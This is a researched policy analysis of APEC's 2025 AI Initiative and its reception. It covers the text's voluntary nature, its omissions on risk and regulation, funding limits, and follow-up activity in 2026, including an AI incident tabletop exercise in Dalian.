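# Analysts' assessments of APEC's AI Initiative and the 2025 Gyeongju summit

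## What APEC leaders agreed on AI, and who has assessed it

Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, including the United States, China, Japan and Russia. On 1 November 2025 its leaders, meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, adopted the APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative (2026–2030), a plan to help members adopt AI, train people to use it and attract investment in the data centres and power grids it needs. It was the first text on AI that APEC's leaders had adopted. The United States and China both joined the initiative, which is nonbinding, like everything APEC adopts. Analysts have since disagreed about what a voluntary agreement is worth, whether it helps the less advanced members, and whether Washington or Beijing gained more from the summit.

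### How APEC works

APEC began in 1989 as an informal dialogue group and has had a small secretariat in Singapore since 1993. Its members call themselves "member economies" because, according to APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they deal with one another as economic entities. The term also allows Hong Kong and Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei) to take part alongside states. Members take on no treaty obligations. They decide by consensus, and each chooses how far to act on a decision. APEC presents this as a strength because it lets economies with very different systems and levels of development work together. It also means that a member can ignore a leaders' declaration without breaking any law or facing a penalty.

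APEC leaders meet once a year to set the direction. Senior officials turn that into a work programme, and the committees and working groups beneath them carry it out, mostly through research, training and the exchange of experience. Together, members contribute only about $5 million a year to the central budget, which has to cover the secretariat as well as projects, though some members pay for extra projects themselves. The chair rotates, and each year's host proposes what members will negotiate that year.

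APEC works by consensus, so any member can block a declaration's wording. At the 2018 summit in Papua New Guinea, the United States and China could not agree on reform of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the host issued a chair's statement instead of a joint declaration, as The Korea Times (2025) recalled. There were fears of a repeat in Gyeongju, where negotiators worked until 7:30 on the last morning, according to The Asia Business Daily's *APEC Concludes with 'Gyeongju Declaration'*. They reached agreement partly by moving the hardest subject, the WTO, to a separate statement by foreign and trade ministers. The Trump administration did not want it in the leaders' declaration. AI seems to have caused much less trouble. When reporters asked South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, about the difficulties, he named trade and investment as the main points of contention, according to Financial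 News' *'Gyeongju Declaration' Omits Multilateral Free Trade Language* (2025).

### From proposal to adoption

South Korea's first proposal was narrower than the Initiative agreed in Gyeongju, but in one respect more demanding. The Korea Times' *Yoon proposes forum for AI standards among APEC economies* (2024) reported that in November 2024 Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, told business leaders in Lima that APEC should have a forum on AI in manufacturing, with a working group to write common standards and certification systems. Common standards would have given members something to comply with, or at least to be measured against, and the Initiative includes nothing of the kind.

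The plan outlasted Yoon, whose impeachment brought Lee to office in June 2025. *First Senior Officials' Meeting of APEC 2025 Successfully Held in Gyeongju* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that Korea named AI cooperation as one of its two key deliverables and offered a set of guiding principles at the year's first senior officials' meeting, which ended on 9 March. By mid-May the proposal had its final name and three parts. An APEC release from May 2025 listed these as a shared outlook, capacity building and investment in "sustainable" AI infrastructure. By November "sustainable" had become "resilient", though the change may mean little because the release is a press summary and not a draft.

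Ministers discussed AI in Incheon in August 2025, at what APEC (2025) called its first Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting. The Asia Business Daily reported that Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's science minister, chaired it and that the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy attended. The ministers' joint statement, which APEC (2025) published on 4 August, covers connectivity, skills and trust in digital systems, and includes a call for "robust policy and risk management strategies". The ministers mention the Initiative in one sentence, commending Korea's work towards finishing it by the end of the year. Some delegations also wanted to discuss Ukraine and Gaza. APEC published a separate chair's statement alongside the joint one, with those delegations' views and other members' reply that APEC is not the place to settle security questions.

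A few days before the summit, Yoo (2025), in *Trump-Xi meeting, AI, demographics in focus at upcoming APEC summit*, expected an AI statement about innovation and growth "rather than governance or risks", which is a fair description of what followed. According to Financial News' *Lee Proposes 'AI Initiative'* (2025), Lee promoted the plan to executives on 29 October as an "AI for All Initiative" and hoped it would become a new standard for APEC. The leaders adopted it on 1 November, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent standing in for President Trump, who had already left. They also endorsed it in paragraph 15 of their general statement, the Gyeongju Declaration, which APEC (2025) published in full the same day.

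### The text

The Initiative, as APEC (2025) published it, has six numbered paragraphs and takes a few minutes to read. Leaders set themselves three objectives:

- economic growth through AI innovation and through AI "ecosystems" that are secure, accessible and reliable;
- fuller participation by all members in the shift to AI, by way of cooperation and capacity building, meaning training, advice and shared experience for economies that have less of their own;
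- wider development and use of AI, supported by energy, efficient technologies and investment in resilient infrastructure.

Twelve actions follow, grouped under three strategic goals. Most of them open with a verb such as encourage, promote, share or support.

The goal of "successful AI transformation" is mainly about members learning where they stand and what others are doing. Leaders encourage each economy to carry out a voluntary review of its readiness for AI and AI's impact on it, and to choose priorities that suit its stage of development. They also want members to exchange policies and good practice, compare themselves with one another, and explore cross-border partnerships between governments and companies, especially for small firms. Finally, they promise to keep improving the "security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" of AI. In their August statement, ministers had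 also included safety, at the start of the list.

Capacity building has the longest set of actions, most of which address a particular group. Civil servants should learn to use AI in public services. Companies, including small ones and startups, should get training fitted to their needs. Workers should get lifelong learning, reskilling and help finding their way through a changing labour market, and the general public should gain basic digital literacy. The last action concerns cooperation between economies. In it, the leaders encourage projects that draw on local knowledge, culture and languages, and acknowledge Korea's decision to set up an Asia-Pacific AI Center, which Korea will fund and run itself.

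The infrastructure the leaders have in mind includes cloud computing and data centres, as well as the power stations and grids that supply them. In one of the document's firmest phrases, members are to "take appropriate measures" to upgrade digital infrastructure so that it meets the demand for data without wasting energy, though members decide which measures are appropriate. The remaining actions concern voluntary private investment, using AI to run energy systems more efficiently (by predicting demand, for example), and talks between governments and business about sharing the cost of new infrastructure.

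In the third paragraph, the leaders acknowledge "member economies' different approaches to their respective AI policies". South Korea was about to bring a comprehensive AI law into force, the Trump administration wanted policies that favoured innovation, and China was promoting a world AI organisation of its own. The clause allowed all three to sign without changing course. The closing paragraph has a similar reservation about flexible implementation and "varying developmental contexts". The text probably could not have won consensus without such wording, and few, if any, national AI policies would conflict with it.

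The leaders rely on APEC's existing groups and procedures to carry out the plan. They encourage APEC's groups to include the Initiative in their work plans and to cooperate with outside advisers, such as APEC's business council and the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), a network of scholars, business people and officials. Two working-level bodies, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group, are to review progress at their annual joint meeting until a final review in 2030. The steering group then passes the results to senior officials in its existing annual report on APEC's internet and digital economy roadmap. Because the leaders set no targets, the reviewers will have to rely mostly on members' own accounts of their activities.

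### Who has commented

Analysts wrote a great deal about the Gyeongju summit, but little of it concerned AI. Their main interest was the meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, in nearby Busan on 30 October. In *What's at stake during Trump's visit to Asia?* (2025), a collection of short pieces by scholars at Brookings, a Washington think tank, only Andrew Yeo named AI as one of the host's themes, and Yeo argued that the bilateral meetings were overshadowing those themes. After the summit, Brookings gathered its scholars again to discuss the Trump–Xi meeting. *Was President Trump's Asia trip a success?*, a podcast from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, also in Washington, covered economic deals, a peace treaty and relations with China.

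Short searches found no assessment of the AI outcome from that centre, from the Lowy Institute in Sydney or from East Asia Forum, a policy site based at the Australian National University. All three follow the region closely, so such an assessment may well exist.

Other analyses followed much the same pattern. *After APEC, Newly Elected Leaders Seek Engagement Amid Tensions* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, opened with the point that the regional agenda had been overshadowed. APF Canada's *APEC Summit Sees Flurry of Deals, Uneasy U.S.-China Truce* was mainly about deals and trade, while Péron-Doise's *APEC Summit*, written for the French institute IRIS, concentrated on Korean diplomacy. *A Pacific Big Enough for Both?*, from the Stockholm institute ISDP, mentioned the Initiative in passing before turning to Trump and Xi.

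That leaves three analysts who discussed the AI outcome itself, none of them in a full article. Kayla Orta, a nonresident fellow at the Atlantic Council in Washington, discussed it most fully. In *How South Korea advanced its trade and technology agenda*, Orta (2025) described the Initiative as a success for South Korea as a middle power, a state with real influence but less weight than the United States or China. Orta also noted that the text does not address regulation, unlike the European Union's AI Act or earlier G7 declarations.

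The United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain in 2023, so Orta's claim that the Initiative was the first documented AI agreement both countries endorsed is too broad. The Korean presidential office made the narrower claim that it was the first AI agreement between *leaders* to include both countries. That also needs qualifying, because the G20's leaders welcomed a set of nonbinding AI principles in Osaka in 2019. The defensible claim is that the Gyeongju summit produced a leaders' text wholly about AI that both countries endorsed.

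Tom Ramage briefly discussed the Initiative in the Korea Economic Institute's *South Korea's Policy Progress from APEC 2025* and thought it likely to lead to more cooperation on AI and digital governance. Eunjung Lim, a professor at Kongju National University, went further in the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *When Diplomacy Still Works*, taking the leaders' words as evidence of a growing consensus that AI is a core governance issue and not merely a tool for productivity. The document does not easily support this reading. Its first sentence mentions productivity and competitiveness, and it hardly discusses governance in Lim's sense of how societies control the technology.

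Some of these writers have ties to South Korea, the summit's host. The Korea Economic Institute is registered in the United States as a foreign agent of the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, a public corporation that the South Korean government set up, and it prints a notice to that effect under Ramage's article. Lim sits on an advisory committee of South Korea's Ministry of Unification. The Atlantic Council organised its review, *A strategic review of the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit*, with the Korea Inter-Parliamentary Exchange Center. These ties are a reason to give somewhat less weight to their praise for South Korea's diplomacy, but they do not make their reading of the AI text wrong, and Ramage's is cautious. Praise in the Korean press calls for the same caution, including The Korea Times' *Gyeongju Declaration cements Korea's leadership amid US-China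 rivalry* (2025), which states its verdict in the headline.

Chinese coverage calls for similar care. *APEC leaders jointly agree on AI vision* (Yang and Sarmiento, 2025) is a favourable report in China Daily, which the Chinese state owns, and it appeared while China was preparing to take over as APEC's host. The first expert it cites, who predicted that Asia would lead the world in AI, was the global AI leader of Deloitte, a consultancy that sells AI services.

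Two days before the leaders adopted anything, Darcie Draudt-Véjares, who studies Korea at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington think tank, published the most useful standard for judging the summit. *South Korea's APEC Moment* (Draudt-Véjares, 2025) argued that a year in the chair allows a mid-sized country to set the agenda, call specialised ministerial meetings and offer its own policies as models for the region. It described AI as a promising field for this because Washington and Beijing were competing to set global standards and most APEC economies lacked the means to develop their own frameworks. South Korea had a comprehensive AI law and was not trying to dominate the technology, so smaller economies might learn from it and avoid choosing between the two powers.

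Draudt-Véjares therefore judged the summit by South Korea's ability to bring diverse economies together around "practical frameworks", showing that regional coordination can serve national sovereignty and shared prosperity at once, rather than by breakthroughs between the great powers. This test is fairer to APEC than asking whether it ended a trade war, but it is also rather easy to pass, at least in part. South Korea plainly brought the members together, since all 21 agreed to the text. Its AI law did not become anyone's template, and the "different approaches" clause points away from a common model. Nobody could know in November 2025 whether the framework was practical. In July 2026 APEC's executive director, Eduardo Pedrosa, called the Initiative "a practical framework" in an APEC release, but the head of the secretariat would be expected to say so.

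## The dispute over a voluntary agreement

Analysts agree that APEC members can ignore the AI Initiative, but disagree about whether such a text is still worth having. Supporters value it mainly for who endorsed it and what it may lead to, while sceptics point to how little members are asked to do. Two of APEC's earlier voluntary agreements give some idea of when members act on them.

### The case in favour

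Orta first points out that South Korea got both the United States and China to endorse the same text when cooperation on AI norms was still "nascent". Orta treats this as part of a longer effort. In 2024, South Korea hosted three international meetings that dealt with AI, including the AI Seoul Summit in May and a conference on military AI in September.

The argument is stronger than Orta makes it. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, which was also nonbinding and had China's signature. That September, President Lee chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI, where Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally. About five weeks later the same administration endorsed APEC's AI Initiative with China and 19 other economies. South Korea needed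 some diplomatic skill to achieve that, although the initiative's wording suggests that the Americans did not have to give up much.

Eunjung Lim defends APEC more broadly, arguing that the forum proved its relevance by giving rivals somewhere to meet, even though it resolved none of their conflicts. Lim concludes that "conversation itself is an achievement". This is a plausible defence of annual summits but a weaker one of the AI Initiative, because Trump and Xi would probably have met in Busan whatever the leaders wrote about AI.

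Lim's claim about AI as a governance issue relies on a loose paraphrase of the Gyeongju Declaration. Lim takes paragraph 15 to be about "responsible and human-centered artificial intelligence". The paragraph uses "human-centered" to describe members' policies on work, education and training, and it does not contain the word "responsible". The Korea Times made a similar slip when it reported that the Initiative would promote "safe, human-centered systems", because the word "safe" does not appear in the Initiative.

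Other supporters expect the benefits to come later. They see APEC as a place where governments can try out ideas at little risk, and they think the ideas that work may become rules, in APEC or elsewhere. Shortly before the summit, Manhit (2025), who heads the Stratbase ADR Institute in the Philippines, called the forum a venue for "the incubation of ideas". The leaders used nearly the same phrase twice in the Gyeongju Declaration, released at the end of the summit (APEC, 2025).

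The fullest version of this argument comes from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy. Its *Beyond western paradigms* (2025) praised APEC for "cooperative implementation", in which members start with practical uses, such as scanning shipping containers with AI, and worry less about abstract principles. Regional forums can then serve as sandboxes where governments test rules on a small scale. In the same project, Turobov, Coyle and Harding's *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025) extended the argument to the African Union, the G20 and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The three collected 327 official documents on AI from 2015 to 2024, 72 of them from APEC, sorted them by theme with the help of a language model and checked the quotations by hand. They concluded that a rule's function matters more than its legal form. They also argued that capacity building can itself be a means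 of enforcement, because help from peers lets members comply without the threat of a penalty.

If that is right, it answers much of the sceptics' case, since capacity building takes up so much of the AI Initiative. But the evidence consists of policy documents and press releases, which can show that APEC and the African Union write about many of the same concerns but not that any government changed a policy as a result. One of the Bennett School's own examples also counts against its argument. After the European Commission proposed its AI regulation in 2021, an APEC document suggested that the region could start "a similar undertaking", but the text that APEC's leaders adopted four years later contains no rules.

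### Was it the first?

Like the Bletchley Declaration, two UN General Assembly resolutions are counterexamples to Orta's claim that the Initiative was the first AI agreement both the United States and China endorsed. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that the United States had drafted and China co-sponsored. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building that the United States co-sponsored.

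The claim does not hold even within APEC, because its ministers had issued a text in August 2025, about three months before the Gyeongju summit. Orta's own article mentions that text. The OECD's *APEC Digital & AI Ministerial Meeting* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of national and international AI policies, describes it as a shared statement that set a common vision for 21 economies.

Seoul's narrower claim about leaders, which the government site Smart City Korea (2025) also made, faces another objection besides the G20 principles. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, though their governments announced this separately and they signed no joint text. China Daily (2025) used the safest wording, correctly calling the initiative the first leader-level consensus on AI "within APEC". Neither objection refutes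 the claim about a leaders' text devoted entirely to AI.

None of this seriously weakens Orta's main argument, because American consent was hard to get in 2025 whether or not anyone had obtained it before.

### What the text leaves out

Reuters reported on the day the summit closed that the leaders' texts contained no mention of AI regulation. Orta noticed the same gap but credited South Korea with building consensus for "AI regulation and innovation", which overstates the result.

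The leaders set no duties, numerical targets or penalties in the text that APEC published. They do not mention testing models before release, reporting incidents, or advanced models as a category. They also do not mention severe risks, such as AI that helps people build biological weapons or that escapes human control. The words "risk", "safety", "regulation" and "governance" do not appear in the text.

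The closest the leaders come to asking for a risk assessment is the voluntary review of each economy's readiness for AI and AI's impact on it. But a member that reviewed only its supply of engineers and data centres could reasonably say it had done what the leaders asked. The leaders also want the public to learn about "responsible use of AI", to raise consumers' confidence, but they ask nothing comparable of the companies that build the models.

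Orta mentions the European Union's AI Act for contrast, but the comparison is awkward because APEC cannot legislate. The Act does show what binding duties look like. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to make them produce harmful output, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company that fails to do so up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

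The G7 is a fairer comparison because its AI texts are voluntary too. In October 2023 its leaders backed a code of conduct under which developers of advanced AI should test their models, watch for incidents after release and consider dangers such as chemical and biological weapons. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a voluntary statement that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". So the APEC initiative's lack of legal force does not explain why the leaders left these subjects out, and US-Chinese rivalry does not fully explain it.

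The omissions are probably partly due to APEC being an economic forum, where some members resist anything that looks like security policy. American policy had also changed since 2023. The AI statement that G7 leaders issued in Canada in June 2025 was about prosperity, energy and adoption by small firms, much like the Gyeongju text. In August, APEC's ministers had still included safety and risk management in their statement. It is not clear who wanted those words out of the leaders' text, but an American objection would fit the administration's position in Paris and at the UN. If that is what happened, the omissions were among the concessions that secured the endorsement Orta praises.

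### Tariffs on environmental goods

Voluntary promises in APEC can change behaviour. In the best-known example, leaders meeting in Vladivostok in 2012 endorsed a list of 54 types of environmental goods, including solar panels and gas filters, and promised to cut tariffs on them to 5% or less by the end of 2015. Lim and Park (2015), in *APEC's Liberalization Efforts on Environmental Goods*, called this a "remarkable accomplishment". The two economists, who worked at a South Korean state research institute, were comparing it with APEC's failed attempt in the late 1990s to open whole sectors to trade voluntarily. That plan collapsed after Japan refused to include fish and forest products.

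This time most members made the cuts they had promised. By January 2016 all 21 had published details of their tariff cuts, which APEC still keeps on a public page, according to APEC (2016), which called the arrangement the first multilateral one of its kind in 20 years. *A Review of the APEC List of Environmental Goods* (Kuriyama, 2021), a study for APEC's research unit, found that some members had missed the deadline by years. Indonesia made its cuts only in early 2021, and Chile and Thailand were still working on theirs.

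Keeping the promise required little change, however. In *Implementation of APEC Environmental Goods List Commitments*, Vijil (2014) calculated that members' tariffs on the listed goods already averaged about 2.6% in 2011. Only 12% of their imports of these goods faced tariffs above the 5% limit. Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore had no tariffs above the limit, so they had none to cut. Vijil, a researcher at the French development institute FERDI, suspected that governments had picked products to suit their own interests.

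The promise probably did matter for a few members. In Vijil's figures, about two-thirds of South Korea's tariff lines for these goods were above 5%, as were 60% of Russia's and more than a third of China's. Kuriyama did not find any of the three above the limit in data for 2020. Russia's cuts are weak evidence because it joined the WTO in 2012 and had to cut many tariffs anyway, but the South Korean and Chinese cuts are harder to explain without the APEC promise. Indonesia's average tariff seems to have risen at first, from 2.9% in Vijil's data for 2011 to above 5% in Kuriyama's for 2020, though the two may have calculated it differently.

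The effect on trade is less certain. World trade in the listed goods grew by 6.4% between 2012 and 2019, compared with 1.9% for all goods. But Kuriyama treats lower tariffs as only one possible cause, alongside environmental regulation, better technology and oil prices.

In January 2014, 14 economies, ten of them APEC members, also used the list as the starting point for talks outside APEC on a binding agreement linked to the WTO. Those who see APEC as an incubator hope for this kind of follow-up, but the talks broke down in December 2016.

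### The privacy rules that left APEC

The Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which APEC leaders endorsed in 2011, work differently. They let companies move personal data between members under a common standard. Each economy decides whether to join, and companies there decide whether to apply for certification. A company that applies makes a public promise to follow the standard, which a regulator can enforce. In 2016, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against a vaporiser maker that had falsely claimed to be certified.

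After ten years, only nine of APEC's 21 members had joined the system, and China and Russia were not among them. APEC works by consensus, so members outside the system could still hold up changes to it. Countries outside APEC could not join. In April 2022 seven of the nine, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced a separate Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum. Australia and Mexico followed, and Britain became an associate in 2023.

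Supporters of APEC can fairly claim this as an idea that began there and grew. But it grew without most of the forum's members, including China, whereas the AI Initiative's main achievement was to include every member.

The Initiative lacks the features that made the two older schemes effective. For tariffs, members had a numerical target, a deadline and a list of customs codes, so outsiders could check who had complied. The privacy rules had a certificate backed by a regulator. The AI Initiative has a final review in 2030, but it is hard to say how a member could fail it. Members will probably meet many of its requests because they were going to train workers and build data centres anyway. If the Initiative leads to common tests or reporting rules for AI, they will most likely come from a smaller group of members that want them. Experience with the privacy rules suggests that such a group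 might end up working outside APEC.

### The first year

South Korea's main opposition party welcomed the Gyeongju Declaration but hoped that it would not "remain a mere formality", The Korea Times reported. APEC's position shifted slightly the following year, at least in its language. Members meeting in Chengdu in July 2026 issued the *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), which again mentioned risks. They encouraged innovation "that addresses risks" and asked economies to consider policies with the same aim. They also encouraged support for open-source models with "strong security assurance", which is more specific than anything on security in the Initiative.

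The statement only encourages these steps. According to an APEC release, participants at the meeting called for greater transparency from AI developers, but the statement does not mention transparency.

In November, just before the Shenzhen summit, the chair of APEC's senior officials, Chen Xu, told reporters that members had discussed "the safe deployment and responsible application of AI", according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The leaders had avoided "safe" in Gyeongju, so its return could be significant, but it could also be a matter of translation. The Chengdu statement uses "secure", and the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safe" or "secure".

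Early assessments of the Shenzhen summit were unenthusiastic. Singh (2026), in *Shenzhen APEC*, credited China with getting all 21 members to adopt an outcome document but saw no breakthrough. Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, found "more pomp and circumstance than substance". None of Zhu's five takeaways concerns the AI Initiative, and the one about technology is mostly about American export controls.

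## Whether the initiative builds capacity

A voluntary agreement can still be useful if it helps governments learn what they need to know. Much of the AI Initiative is about training and shared experience, and its supporters think APEC is better at this than at making rules. Critics object that APEC has little money for the work and no agreed way to tell whether it succeeds.

### The case for training

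APEC's projects are mostly workshops, seminars, training courses and research. According to APEC's project guidebook (APEC, 2021), they should help members, particularly developing ones, improve their policies, regulations and institutions. This suits a forum without binding rules because officials from Peru and Singapore, for example, can share their experience of using AI in customs offices without first agreeing on how to regulate it.

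Eduardo Pedrosa, APEC's executive director, made much the same argument at APEC's AI forum in Chengdu in July 2026. He called members' different stages of development "an opportunity for economies to exchange experiences and learn from one another", according to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026). Participants said the challenge had shifted from building more powerful models to putting AI to use. If they are right, a shortage of skills may hold most members back more than the lack of a leading AI company.

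PECC, the advisory network, also wants more training. In a briefing to senior officials, PECC (2026) warned that unequal access to investment, reliable energy, digital infrastructure, technical expertise and institutional capacity could widen the AI divide within and between economies. Training can improve expertise and institutions, but it cannot supply investment, electricity or data centres.

The CADE project, which works with civil-society groups on digital policy, was sympathetic to the statement that APEC's digital and AI ministers adopted in 2026. CADE's *APEC adopts regional AI agenda focused on connectivity, skills, and trusted AI* highlighted voluntary technical assistance for economies with fewer resources, and AI literacy programmes that would include policymakers. CADE acknowledged that the commitments are voluntary but thought they gave members a common reference point.

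Experts quoted in Chinese state media went further. In China Daily's *APEC role in AI cooperation draws praise* (2026), Zhang Jingjia of Nankai University's APEC Study Center called APEC "a natural vehicle for narrowing the AI development gap" because leading and emerging AI economies meet there on the same terms, which Zhang said other forums struggle to achieve. But the UN also brings these economies together, along with many poorer countries, and Zhang gave no example of a gap that APEC had narrowed. Kang Hogu, who directs a Sino-Korean institute in Daegu, saw "a shift from vision to action" in the 2026 ministerial statement, a surprising description given that it was a second statement.

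### What APEC can pay for

The objection about funding is hard to trace to named analysts. *Asia-Pacific Set to Dominate Global AI Race After APEC Summit Agreement*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinCentral, cited unnamed analysts who complained that the Initiative had no binding commitments or measurable funding targets. According to the article, funding for an APEC project is usually capped at $125,000 to $150,000.

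That range is right for only some of APEC's funds. The table shows six funds that an AI training project might apply to, with APEC's amounts and ceilings for the second funding round of 2026. The ceilings cover only APEC's contribution, so a member can add money to make a project larger.

| Fund | Available | Ceiling per project |
|---|---|---|
| APEC Support Fund, general fund | $1,638,900 | $150,000 |
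| Digital innovation sub-fund | $889,500 | None stated |
| Trade and investment account | $593,300 | $100,000 |
| General Project Account | $501,500 | None stated |
| Small-business sub-fund | $382,900 | $125,000 |
| Sub-fund on digitalisation for green transitions | $113,800 | $150,000 |

These six funds had about $4.1 million in total, and AI proposals would have to compete with proposals on other subjects for most of it. All of APEC's project funds together had $14.2 million, down from $15.7 million in the equivalent round a year earlier, according to APEC's *Funding Sources*. Much of the money outside the six funds is for other purposes, such as energy efficiency, legal reform and cleaning up the sea.

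The digital innovation sub-fund is the most natural source of money for AI. The Digital Economy Steering Group, which will also help review the Initiative, decides which proposals the sub-fund supports. Since 2019 South Korea has given it $4.2 million, Taiwan $2.25 million and Australia about $387,000. APEC lists no contribution to it from the United States or China, though China has given $1 million to the sub-fund on green transitions, which covers some uses of AI.

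If APEC paid for ten AI projects a year at $150,000 each for all five years of the Initiative, it would spend $7.5 million, or about $357,000 for each of its 21 members. If the money went only to the 11 members that APEC's 2021 guidebook treats as eligible for travel funding, a group that includes China and Russia, each would get about $682,000 over the five years. APEC has not announced such a plan. Actual spending could be higher, since two of the funds have no stated ceiling and members can pay for extra projects themselves.

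It could also be lower, because some applicants request less than the maximum. APEC's project database lists a Korean startup forum with $99,997 from APEC and $100,000 in co-funding. Fifteen other members co-sponsored the forum.

Getting the money takes time. The official proposing a project writes a short concept note and finds at least two other members to co-sponsor it. Members of the body in charge of the fund then check that the proposal is eligible. Under the APEC guidebook, one member's objection at this stage can stop the proposal for that round. The secretariat ranks the remaining proposals by average score and works down the list until the money runs out. Each of the two annual rounds attracts more applications than APEC can fund, according to APEC's *Applying for Funds*.

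In the first round after the Gyeongju summit, officials had to submit concept notes by 5 March 2026 and were due to hear the results on 5 June, according to APEC's (2026) timetable. Those who succeeded then had to write a full proposal, so it would be unfair to expect finished AI projects from that round by October.

The shortage of money limits the Initiative but is not a decisive objection, because advice costs less than data centres and the leaders expected private investors to pay for most of the infrastructure. The objection about measuring results is stronger, though it applies less to projects that take APEC money, which must submit monitoring and completion reports and take part in a longer-term evaluation. When a member pays the whole cost, APEC only encourages a completion report. This weaker rule would apply to the Initiative's best-known project, which South Korea has promised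 to fund alone.

### The Asia-Pacific AI Center

The Asia-Pacific AI Center was still unfinished more than a year after the Gyeongju summit. According to ChinaTechNews' *Lee outlines Korea's role in APEC cooperation on AI, energy, inclusive growth* (2026), President Lee told APEC leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the center was "now being established" and would become a hub for regional cooperation. That wording may overstate its progress, since the Korean phrase in the headline of Choi (2026), *李대통령 “추진 중인 아태 AI센터…인공지능 협력·혁신 구심점될 것”*, is closer to "being pursued".

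The centre's site was still undecided in July, when Gyeongju's mayor, Joo Nak-young, campaigned for the city in a newspaper column. *APEC의 성공, 이제는 아태 AI센터로 이어져야 한다* (Joo, 2026) proposed that Gyeongju host training and policy exchanges while nearby Pohang handled research. Joo has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the column suggests how the centre might be funded, as it describes the project as based on South Korea's development aid. Aid would suit a centre for less advanced members, and APEC's limits on project funding would not apply to it. South Korea does not appear to have announced a budget, an opening date or any courses.

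The South Korean government has a separate plan with a confusingly similar name, the "Asia-Pacific AI Hub", a special zone where AI companies would get lighter regulation and priority access to government computing power. Park (2026), in *글로벌 이어 '아태 AI 허브'까지…韓, 세계 AI 거점 속도낸다*, reported that the hub would receive 10.5 billion won in 2026, with further support until 2030, and that Ulsan and Pohang had entered the competition to host it. The 2026 funding is roughly $7 million, nearly the five-year total for all of APEC in the illustration above. South Korea may link the two projects later, but the hub's budget does not show how much the Center will have to spend.

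China has started centres of its own, which the Initiative allowed for by acknowledging "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies". In September it set up one in Guangzhou to help small firms use AI and invited APEC members to take part, according to Beijing Daily's *亚太人工智能赋能中小企业发展合作中心成立* (2026). Its tasks include policy research, sharing experience and capacity building. China also plans a centre in Shenzhen's Qianhai district for cooperation on moving data across borders, which China Daily presented as further evidence of action.

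### Suzhou and Chengdu

Most other activity in 2026 took place at meetings China hosted. Trade ministers met in Suzhou in May and adopted a statement mainly about trade, supply chains and services. It also included measures on AI cooperation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *APEC ministers responsible for trade's joint statement including measures on AI cooperation* (2026).

When the digital and AI ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July, they agreed to promote affordable AI tools for small firms, suited to local needs and regional languages, and to expand vocational training. Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the session, emphasised "lightweight digital tools" that small firms could use to compete, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). The ministers' plans are more practical than much of what the leaders wrote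 in Gyeongju, since a small firm in Indonesia may have little use for a model that works best in English.

The next day's High-Level Forum on AI produced the statement on AI development that again mentioned risks. APEC members promised to promote accessible training and welcomed knowledge sharing, but set no targets and pledged no money. Their firmest promise was to hold policy dialogues on AI during the steering group's plenary meetings. China also helped to publish a collection of examples of how members use digital technology and AI. The collection could give officials ideas, though it is hard to know how many will act on them.

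Some of the best examples of capacity building in the region have little to do with APEC. *APEC meetings in Chengdu promotes AI development, cooperation* (Yan, 2026), a feature from China's state news agency, opens with a chatbot that could help a learner in Bangkok. The chatbot runs on a learning platform from the ASEAN Foundation, with support from Google's charitable arm. Its language models come from AI Singapore, a national programme, and a flagship model in the family builds on an open-source model from the Chinese company Alibaba. APEC's leaders want to encourage this kind of cooperation, but it should not be counted as a result of their Initiative.

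### The Dalian exercise

On 24 August, PECC and AI Safety Asia, a non-profit group, ran a tabletop exercise in Dalian alongside a meeting of APEC's senior officials. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary crisis and decide what they would do. About 40 people from governments, businesses, universities and think tanks in a dozen economies took part. Luo and Miailhe (2026), who belong to PECC's Chinese and French Pacific committees, believe it was the first exercise of its kind at a senior officials' meeting.

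The participants played regional experts facing an AI-related disruption to shipping and trade. They worked in two groups over three rounds. In each round, they recorded how worried they were, how much economic damage they expected and how well they understood the cause. Concern and expected damage rose sharply from the second round, while understanding stayed low until late in the exercise. The organisers concluded that a response plan will start too late if it waits for someone to confirm the cause.

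That conclusion is sensible, but the exercise is weak evidence for it because the organisers wrote the scenario and presumably controlled when participants learned about the cause. Luo and Miailhe also describe the pattern without giving the scores.

Their other findings depend less on the timing of clues. Participants had no agreed channel for contacting other economies, so they improvised and lost time. They also lacked a common way to recognise and classify AI incidents. The OECD published a framework for reporting such incidents in 2025, but China, for one, is not an OECD member. Each AI system in the scenario did what its operator wanted, and the trouble came from the way the systems interacted, not from an attack.

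Both groups asked for much the same things: a pre-agreed channel between technical staff and trade officials, clear responsibility with a human involved, and cooperation on standards. These requests go well beyond the Initiative, which does not cover incident reporting. PECC still raised the subject with senior officials by presenting the exercise as a contribution to the Initiative. That may be a better argument for APEC's loose approach to capacity building than workshops on digital skills are.

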